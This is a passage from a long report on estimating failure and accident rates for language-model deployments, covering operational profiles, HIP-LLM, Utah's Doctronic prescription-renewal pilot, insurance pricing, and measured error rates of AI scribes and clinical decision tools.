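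| Who judges | Anyone who looks | Specification and plant records | Rules, people or other models, which may be biased |
| The random process | Yes-or-no results | Yes-or-no results for a fixed version | Often graded results, affected by earlier messages |
| Links between results | None | None, if the system resets fully | Shared users, documents and memory |
| The operational profile | Nothing to describe | Frequency of each demand at the plant | A changing mix of users, languages and purposes |
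| Small changes in the input | Irrelevant | Covered by the requirements | Rewording a request may change the answer |
| Uncertainty | Standard formulas | Methods for rare events | Errors in the profile and the judging, as well as chance |
| How long the result holds | While the coin is unchanged | While software and plant are unchanged | Until the model, instructions, filters or users change |

Most conventional software has nothing close to this sensitivity to wording. A calculator can ignore spaces, so "17+25" and "17 + 25" give the same answer. Zhao cites experiments in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be steadier, but a profile that includes "questions about a child's dose" still has to cover how parents phrase them. If testers write full sentences and worried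 parents type fragments, the tests may give the wrong failure probability even though they cover the right task.

Zhao illustrates a complete claim with an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. The company will accept a version only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or a disclosure of private information. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company rejects the version. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that with 95% confidence.

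A low failure rate in such a test does not prove that a system is safe. Some failures harm nobody, and an attacker will choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble instead of following the profile. Zhao also leaves AI agents for later work, since an agent can do damage along the way and still produce a correct final answer. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has tested its parts together.

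### A method that works with ranges

A method called HIP-LLM carries out part of this programme. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks follow a stated profile.

The method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as two kinds of Python problem. It uses results in one subdomain to inform its estimates for the others in the same domain, which helps when some have few tests. It treats domains as unrelated, on the grounds that skill at coding is little evidence of skill at law. It then uses the profile's shares to combine the subdomain figures into a figure for each domain, and the domain figures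 into one for the whole model.

Like other Bayesian methods, HIP-LLM starts from a prior, which is a belief held before seeing the data. Suppose a coin gives 3 heads in 10 tosses. An analyst whose prior is worth two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails estimates the chance of heads at 5 in 14, or 36%. A less exact analyst might say only that the prior is worth between one and three of each, in which case the estimate could be anywhere from 29% to 43%. (The paper uses this example but gives 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for the priors it lists.) HIP-LLM reports such ranges throughout, so a reader can see how much the result depends on the prior. With plenty of data, the range becomes narrow.

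HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. This suits a benchmark, or an assistant that answers one question per session, but not a companion chatbot that someone talks to for months or an agent whose early mistakes affect its later steps.

The paper's test results show how much a profile can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On RACE-H, which uses multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams, it scored 55.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Here are the failure rates for two invented mixes of these questions:

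| Mix of questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 16% | 11% |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 38% | 15% |

For GPT-4o with the first mix, the calculation is 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8% = 16.2%. The gap widens over a series of tasks. GPT-4o has a 17% chance of getting ten questions in a row right with the first mix and a less than 1% chance with the second.

The profile matters much less for Sonnet, whose two scores are close together. It also rarely changes which model is better, since GPT-4o has the lower failure rate only if BoolQ questions make up more than about 97% of use. These results are somewhat uncertain because the paper's table puts GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H, while its description of a chart of the same results puts GPT-4o second.

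Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage profile, so they set each task's share of use in proportion to the number of questions in its benchmark, which gave reasoning 85% and coding 15%. They say this profile is a stand-in and unsuitable for a real deployment.

### What people use AI for

AI companies publish some figures that could help build a profile. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It sorts them by topic, by whether they are work-related, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing a view or feeling. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and seeking information. Making, finding or analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use and accounts for 7.8% of messages.

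United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that, as of June 2025, practical guidance made up 29% of messages, seeking information 24%, writing 24% and computer programming 4.2%. Writing has a larger share of work-related conversations, about 40% in OpenAI's data, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

Anthropic publishes a similar study, the Anthropic Economic Index, on the use of its Claude models. It separates work, coursework and personal use, and shows that use is heavily concentrated in high-income countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that both companies apply fixed categories and release only summaries, so outside researchers can't reclassify the conversations.

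Researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations, with names and contact details removed. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The researchers also used a program to group the conversations without OpenAI's categories, and it found clusters that those categories hide, such as health in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants were recruited through a website for paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men, so the results don't represent whole countries.

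Categories this broad make harm hard to estimate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that "practical guidance" includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. If health questions became a larger part of the category, the rate of harm could rise, but the published profile would not change as long as the category stayed at 29% of all messages.

OpenAI's figures also leave out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says the omission probably understates business and technical use, which includes much of the work where an unsupervised mistake could be expensive. The figures count messages, so a long conversation about one problem weighs more than a short one. Automated classifiers assign the labels, according to OpenAI's *Signals global report*, so the profile includes the classifiers' mistakes.

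A worldwide average is unlikely to match any one group of users. In Brazil and Colombia, for example, more than 10% of messages involve images or other media. Individual habits also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories and finds that, six months after signing up, people have tried twice as many kinds of task as they had at the start.

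A business with its own assistant is in a better position to describe how it is used, because it can read a sample of the conversations, choose categories that separate risky requests from harmless ones, and count whole tasks. The public studies are most useful to it for finding uses it forgot to list.

### Carrying a result over to a new use

A company may test a program under one operational profile and then find that its customers have a different one. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust the result without repeating the tests.

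Bishop starts with an upper limit for a program under the original profile. Suppose it has *N* faults, and testers correct each one as soon as it causes a failure. After *T* tests, a fault that causes frequent failures has probably gone, and one that almost never causes a failure adds little risk. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in *T* tests. Adding up the worst case for every fault gives

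chance that the next test fails < *N* ÷ (*e* × *T*)

where *e* is about 2.718. With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 2,700.

To adapt this limit to a new profile, Bishop divides the number of times each segment of the program's code runs per use under the new profile by the number under the tests. The new limit is the old one multiplied by the average of these ratios, weighted by segment length.

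Suppose a program runs an opening segment and then one of two branches, and all three segments are the same length. If the tests used each branch half the time and customers use the first branch 99% of the time, the ratios of customer use to test use are 1, 1.98 and 0.02. Their average is 1, so the limit stays the same. If instead the tests used the first branch 99% of the time and customers use both equally, the ratio for the second branch is 50, and the limit becomes 17 times as high.

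The effect was much larger in a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. The predicted limit on its failure rate rose 346-fold when most test inputs were near the middle of their range and most inputs in use were near the extremes. When testers spread the inputs evenly, switching to either of the other patterns multiplied the limit by only 0.90 or 1.21. The program had 12 known faults, so Bishop could calculate its failure rates before and after a switch, and they stayed below the predicted limits.

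The method assumes that each fault sits in one segment, that faults are equally likely in every line, and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop calls some of these assumptions questionable, but he expects most of the errors to be small or on the safe side.

Methods that count how often each segment of code runs fit language models badly. A model runs much the same code whether it is answering a question about paracetamol or writing a poem, so the counts would show almost nothing about a change of use. An analyst can still compare the profiles by weighting each task's measured failure rate by its new share of use. For any mix of the same tasks, the overall failure rate must lie between the lowest and highest task rates, so an analyst can bound it without guessing what users will do. For GPT-4o, that range is wide, from 9% to 45% for any mix of the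 two kinds of reading question.

Bishop's advice to give rarely used parts extra tests also applies here. If dose questions are 1% of a pharmacy assistant's work, 1,000 tests drawn from the profile would include only about 10 of them. The pharmacy would learn more by testing 500 dose questions and 500 others, then weighting the results by each group's real share of the work. It would also be better prepared if dose questions became more common.

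### Several models in one workflow

Companies increasingly combine several AI agents in one workflow, where one agent's mistake can pass to the next. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to such workflows. They count one complete input to the workflow as one demand, estimate how often each agent fails on each kind of input, and calculate how those failures combine. They then use the profile to calculate the failure rate for the whole workflow.

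The example system reads official web pages and lists the hazard warnings for a chemical. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps each warning that at least two of them report. In the test, each model attempted each of nine substances ten times. The assumed profile was 20% substances with one warning and 80% with several.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
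| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its observed results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected well against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than using the best one alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and if it failed on 5% of inputs, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

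The method also allows for an uncertain profile. When the share of single-warning substances could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the calculated range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. In this example, better evidence about the models would narrow the result more than better evidence about use. But the profile was an assumption, and ten attempts at one substance are much weaker evidence than attempts at ten substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the ranges became so wide that the test couldn't distinguish the vote from the best model.

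For real use, they propose estimating the profile from a log. If 40 of 200 logged requests are of one kind, their formula, with a typical setting, gives a share between 19.8% and 20.8% for that kind. This range reflects only the choice of prior. An analyst should also allow for sampling error, since a true share anywhere from about 15% to 26% could produce 40 such requests in 200 by chance.

### Whether the tasks need anything in common

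An operational profile can cover tasks as different as writing a cover letter and answering a question about a dose. Critics of an overall accident rate object that these tasks share no activity that anyone could count, but the profile doesn't require a shared activity. It needs a rule for what counts as one task, the share of use that each kind of task makes up, and the failure probability for each kind. The result is the chance that the next task, drawn at random from a particular group's use, will go wrong. To get an accident rate instead, the analyst replaces each failure probability with the chance that the task ends in harm.

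This is a good answer for a hospital or a shop that can describe its own use. It is a weaker defence of a single figure for a whole model, because each group of users has its own profile and so its own rate. Zhao accepts this, and would ask how often specified users will encounter a specified failure instead of how good a model is in general. Someone must also still choose how to count tasks, and a cover letter may count for as much as a six-hour programming job.

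Uses that nobody listed are a harder problem. Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 attempts at the listed tasks, and 0.1% of requests fit none of them. Without evidence about those requests, the analyst can't rule out that all of them fail, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 in 10,000. More tests of the listed tasks would not narrow that range. The company would have to test the unlisted requests or stop the assistant from answering them.

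## Limiting the use so that a rate has a meaning

A company that lets its assistant act only on listed requests can count those requests and look for harms that follow from them. In January 2026, Utah began a trial of this kind of restricted use with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions.

Doctronic already ran a free chatbot that answers health questions, and says it has handled more than 14 million chats. The chats are anonymous by default, so the company can't easily find out whether anyone came to harm. The renewal service runs on the same website, but it does one job for people whose identity the company has checked.

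### From chatbot to renewal service

The limits on the service come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025. They show how to turn a general system into a bounded deployment:

1. State the purpose and the users. The AI renews existing prescriptions for Utah residents, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment.
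2. Restrict the inputs. Patients prove who they are and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records.
3. Restrict the actions. The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, which leaves out controlled substances.
4. Refuse or hand over the rest. If the software can't read the label or match the name, Doctronic turns the request down. If the records conflict or the patient's answers suggest a complication, a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.
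5. Log everything. Doctronic records each decision and tells the state every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed.

Enforcing the third step in software is safer than relying on the model's instructions. A persistent user may get the model to ignore an instruction, but a separate program that checks each renewal against the list will block an unlisted drug whatever the model writes.

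The log supplies the exposure, since each request has a drug, a date and an outcome. It could also make harms easier to find. Doctronic knows who received each renewal, so it could phone patients a month later or, with their consent, check hospital records. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report a bad health outcome only if it becomes aware of one.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is mildly reassuring, but a patient who reacted badly to a renewed drug might have told only the hospital.

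### A worksheet for the boundary

Khlaaf, who argues that nobody can assess a general model without stated conditions of use, also provides a list of what those conditions should cover. It has five categories, which an assessor could fill in like this for prescription renewals:

| Category | What it covers | Entry for prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Human health: renewing a listed drug at its existing dose |
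| Users and agents | People who use, run or check the system, or whom it affects | Patients, Doctronic's staff, reviewing physicians, pharmacists |
| Vector | Points where a hazard can enter or spread | Label photos, pharmacy records, patients' answers, the model, the link to pharmacies |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more harm | Age, pregnancy, disability, language |
| Assets | Things the company must keep secure and working | Identity documents, health data, the drug list, the AI itself |

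The assessor lists the hazards in every category, even the categories that seem harmless. Suppose a hospital doctor stops a patient's blood pressure drug, but the pharmacy records still show an active prescription. The AI might renew it. The vector is the input data, and older patients may be most at risk because they often take several drugs. The assessor calculates the risk by multiplying the hazard's probability by its severity, adds a safeguard such as a question about recent hospital stays, and calculates the risk again. The assessor repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

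Khlaaf leaves the estimation of those probabilities to future work, so the worksheet defines a rate but gives no value for it. Its entries also need to be more precise. "Human health" is far too broad to be a boundary. A list of drugs would work better, because two people will nearly always agree on whether a drug is on it.

A clear list of drugs doesn't make every prescription renewal simple. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look, because the right decision may depend on new symptoms, laboratory results or other illnesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memo mentions a kidney test as relevant to its use.

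The users row needs a new entry whenever the human checks change. Under the agreement, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review renewals afterwards, and from then on they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. An accident rate from the first phase would therefore describe the AI and a physician working together.

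In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every decision in the first phase. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

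### What the pilot has measured

Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages without a number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
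| Handed the case over | Agreed | 193 |
| Handed the case over | Thought it too cautious | 87 |

A second physician then looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This is a lenient standard, since the figure could be no higher than 91% if both had to approve. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

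These figures are closer to an error rate than to an accident rate. A physician's request for a blood test doesn't mean that a patient was injured, and a renewal that both physicians approve can still hurt someone.

The results also apply to only one version of the boundary, which may soon change. The state's memo proposes taking flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off the list and adding screening questions before the AI renews any of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Doctronic hopes to add drugs later, possibly including injections. An analyst can account for a removed drug by dropping it from both the harms and the renewals of earlier months, but adding a drug is harder because the old records contain no evidence about it.

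Doctronic can also widen the use without changing the list of drugs. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more requests. If the AI approved the 87 requests per 1,000 on which physicians found it too cautious, renewals would rise from 720 to 807 per 1,000, and the added renewals would be ones it had previously considered doubtful. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warns of such "scope creep" in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), although she considers most of the listed drugs low-risk.

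Even when the AI's use is limited, its accident rate depends on who the patients are. The state acknowledges in its memo that nobody knows how people who choose an AI renewal differ from other patients. If they are healthier than average, the rate measured among them will be too low for a clinic that sends all its patients to the service.

### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose, so a company can't advertise a use and then exclude it in the small print. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning other ways people are likely to use the system.

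A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the Act has separate rules for such models. The provider must document the tasks it intends the model to perform and the types of system the model can be built into. For a large language model, the documented tasks might be "writing, coding and answering questions", which excludes very few uses.

The purpose becomes specific when somebody uses the model for a particular task. If a company sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the company takes on the provider's duties for that use once the delayed high-risk rules apply. Those duties then cover a specific deployment, and someone could calculate a rate for it. But if a single recruiter quietly pastes CVs into a chatbot, a regulator is unlikely to find out.

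### How use escapes the boundary

The recruiter's CVs are only one example of use outside an approved purpose. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug may ask whether to take two tablets tonight. A nurse whose clinic has approved an AI for summarising notes may use it to choose a dose. An agent that can't complete a renewal because the pharmacy is out of stock may ask the pharmacist for a different drug. The agent's instructions may allow it to contact the pharmacy, but nobody expected it to change the treatment.

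Some people will also try to break the boundary on purpose. The state reports that an outside team found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system when it attacked the system as a test. The state still thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

The proportion of requests that fall outside the boundary doesn't show how well it works, because a good system refuses them or hands them over. The more useful measure is the leak, meaning the requests the system should have refused or handed over but acted on anyway:

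leak = out-of-scope requests acted on ÷ all requests acted on

To estimate the leak, which is the share of requests the system acted on that were out of scope, a company can have people read a random sample of the log. If 30 of 2,000 such requests were out of scope, the leak is 1.5%, with a likely range of about 1.0% to 2.1%. Doctronic's plan includes software that looks for conversations straying from renewals, and a language model that reviews every conversation. Both could find out-of-scope requests faster than human readers, but someone would need to check them for mistakes.

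The approved system's log doesn't cover other tools, so it has no record if the nurse pastes a patient's drug list into a public chatbot. To estimate how often this happens, the clinic would need network records or an anonymous staff survey, and neither is likely to give a precise figure.

Harms from leaked requests should count, because a boundary that fails is part of how the deployment works. But they should have their own line, much as researchers report off-label prescriptions separately. Here is an invented example:

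| Requests acted on | Number | Harms | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 990,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Out of scope | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

Out-of-scope requests are 1% of the total but cause half of the harm. A company that left those harms out would report half the true rate for the deployment and would have no reason to fix the boundary. Reporting only the overall rate would also hide how much of the harm comes from out-of-scope requests.

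The company has to write down its scope before any harm occurs. Suppose a patient takes a listed blood thinner, doesn't mention a daily aspirin, and bleeds after a renewal. This harm belongs in the first row because the drug was on the list and the state's memo proposes that the AI ask about aspirin before renewing it. The patient's omission doesn't put the harm out of scope, though Doctronic might be tempted to say it does.

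### Where insurers draw the line

Insurers have a financial reason to define uses carefully, because they pay for the harms that the definition covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurers have not yet done this for AI agents. Most of the risk is in "silent coverage", where policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability may cover harm from AI without mentioning it. Insurers haven't priced that risk, and some have begun to exclude it.

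Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, want policies that explicitly cover AI. Doctronic says it has such a malpractice policy. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician.

An insurer's boundary can differ from the deployment's. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the underlying model's supplier. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could bring claims from many customers at once. If such a fault led to wrong renewals, any resulting injuries would count towards the service's accident rate even though the insurer paid nothing.

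Claims can also miss injuries when a company limits its liability. Doctronic's terms of service said it could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Few injured patients would sue for $200, so an accident rate based on claims under those terms would be much too low. The state has proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

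To set a price, an insurer needs the rate, the amount of use and the cost of each claim:

expected payout = number of renewals × claims per renewal × average cost of a claim

Suppose one renewal in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $200,000. The expected payout is then $2 per renewal. Becker's reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so the payout would take half the fee. If the insurer charged a fixed annual premium based on 100,000 renewals and the company processed 300,000, expected payouts would be three times what the insurer planned for. Charging a premium for each renewal would avoid this. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model suppliers to track how much AI each client uses, which would make such pricing easier.

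They don't expect insurers to learn the claims rate in the traditional way, by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims accumulate. AI agents are too general and change too quickly, so the figures would always be out of date. They suggest that insurers use test scores as a partial substitute for claims, and adjust the price for a system's design and safeguards. A narrow service such as prescription renewal should suit the traditional method better than a general agent, because its task stays the same even when the model improves.

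### Whether this is still a rate for general-purpose AI

A sceptic could object that limiting the use avoids the question of whether general-purpose AI can have an accident rate. Doctronic's renewal service has a countable exposure because the state and the company removed almost everything general about it, so its accident rate would be that of a prescription service that contains a language model.

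The objection is correct that the rate describes only renewals. It would be misleading to quote harms per renewal as evidence of how the underlying model would perform in a law firm, or even of how Doctronic's own chatbot performs. But a patient deciding whether to use the renewal service, a state deciding whether to allow it and an insurer deciding what to charge all need that rate.

Limiting a model's use doesn't make the model itself less general. Patients can still type whatever they like, and the model can still produce almost any reply. Unlike a conventional online form, it can give unexpected advice about doubling a dose, so its deployments need a measurement of how often conversations go outside the limits.

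The objection is strongest for assistants that people use because they are general. Doctronic could calculate harms per renewal and still know nothing about the rate of harm from its free chatbot. If it restricted the chatbot to a list of approved questions, people with other questions would probably ask another chatbot, and the harms to them would disappear from Doctronic's figures without becoming rarer.

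## Error rates measured in bounded uses of language models

People have counted language models' mistakes in several bounded uses, including Utah's prescription service. Researchers have also measured error rates for AI that writes up medical consultations, advises clinicians, researches law and answers questions about the news. The task and the definition of a mistake are public in each case. But nearly all of the results are error rates, and only two of the main studies, both at the same group of clinics in Kenya, also checked how the patients fared.

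### Notes written by AI

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. Its errors are fairly easy to define because a reviewer can compare the note with what people said.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) asked 50 doctors to check notes that a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support, which the paper calls a hallucination. The notes also left out relevant information from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as "major", meaning that they could change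 the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The rates per sentence are small, but the same results come to 42 hallucinated sentences and 380 omissions per 100 notes of about 29 sentences each.

These rates are also averages over 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. With one of the best prompts, it produced only one. The 1.47% figure therefore includes set-ups too error-prone for a company to reasonably sell, and it isn't the rate of any product a hospital could buy.

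*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a commercial AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes on their patients' visits. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan.

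These physicians knew what had happened in the room, but they were rating their own visits, partly from memory. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the hospital had asked for.

A more recent study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. It collected most of the notes in August 2026 and found at least one verified failure in 177 of 565, or 31.3%. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, recording 500 mg up to four times a day when the doctor had said up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day. Another recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible, a mistake that could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have taken place,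 because the consultations were by telephone.

Some of these failures would be less likely in a hospital. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and when a name was missing they tended to invent one. One note listed a patient as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that only a third of GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits were free of errors, and that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

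### How the reviewer's standard sets the rate

Fox and colleagues used AI to find errors, then measured how much their own method affected the result. An AI model searched every note 12 times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these, and a third model broke ties. Their instructions were to reject an error if the note was at all defensible, and 618 errors remained after this review.

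The researchers then changed Claude Opus 5's instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 alleged errors. They told the model to accept an alleged error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the patient's record. The notes, the transcripts and the model's settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer | When to accept an alleged error | Alleged errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
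|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Only if the note is indefensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Only if the note is indefensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreaker | Only if the note is indefensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | If a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The scribes' measured error rate on these notes was either 28% or 97%, depending on one instruction to the reviewer. With the same instruction, changing the reviewing model roughly doubled the share of notes marked as having an error.

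Fox and colleagues don't claim that any of these rates is the true one. When clinicians checked a sample of the errors the panel had accepted, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician outside the study upheld 12 of 12. The clinicians also checked 13 errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and thought all of them were genuine. So the headline figure of 31.3% probably leaves out many mistakes that a doctor would want to fix.

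Differences in method may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, compared with 23% in their own. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with an omission, as Taylor and colleagues did, the two results were close, at 15.4% and 18%.

### Mistakes in what the scribe hears

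A scribe can also make errors by mishearing speech or misreading a label. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used both video and sound to record simulated conversations about patients' medicines. Compared with a human record, its output had 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, or about 2%. Nine were wrong dates of birth, and in another the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

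AI scribes can copy interpreters' mistakes into their notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting patients' words, the scribes repeated 8 and 10, respectively.

An AI scribe that accurately records an interpreter's mistake has made no error by the standard Asgari and colleagues used, because the transcript supports the note. But the note is still wrong about the patient, so a hospital where many patients need interpreters would have to count these mistakes too, whoever is to blame.

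### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the officer fills it in. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

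In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a first month in which staff got used to it, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

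The published results imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. The lower rates are for clinical officers with GPT-4o checking their work, not for GPT-4o alone.

The rates also depend heavily on who did the rating. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the physicians didn't know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreements affect the comparison between groups less than they affect the rates.

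Other reviews have looked at the AI's advice directly. Penda's staff checked 100 cases soon after launching the first version in 2024 and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by trained physicians of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, a random sample of 99 cases would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice, so the two reviews almost certainly differed in what they counted as harmful or in the kind of cases they covered.

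The physicians who reviewed the 1,469 records also judged that the advice followed local guidelines in all but 14. In at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful advice, the advice was therefore judged to follow the guidelines.

A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used the second version of the tool between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the advice that came with 1,000 red alerts and rated 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. The lower total, 4.2% compared with 7.8% in the earlier review, doesn't show that the advice had become safer, because the tool raises a red alert only when it detects a serious problem, whereas the earlier review covered records in general.

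### A rate from the clinics' own logs

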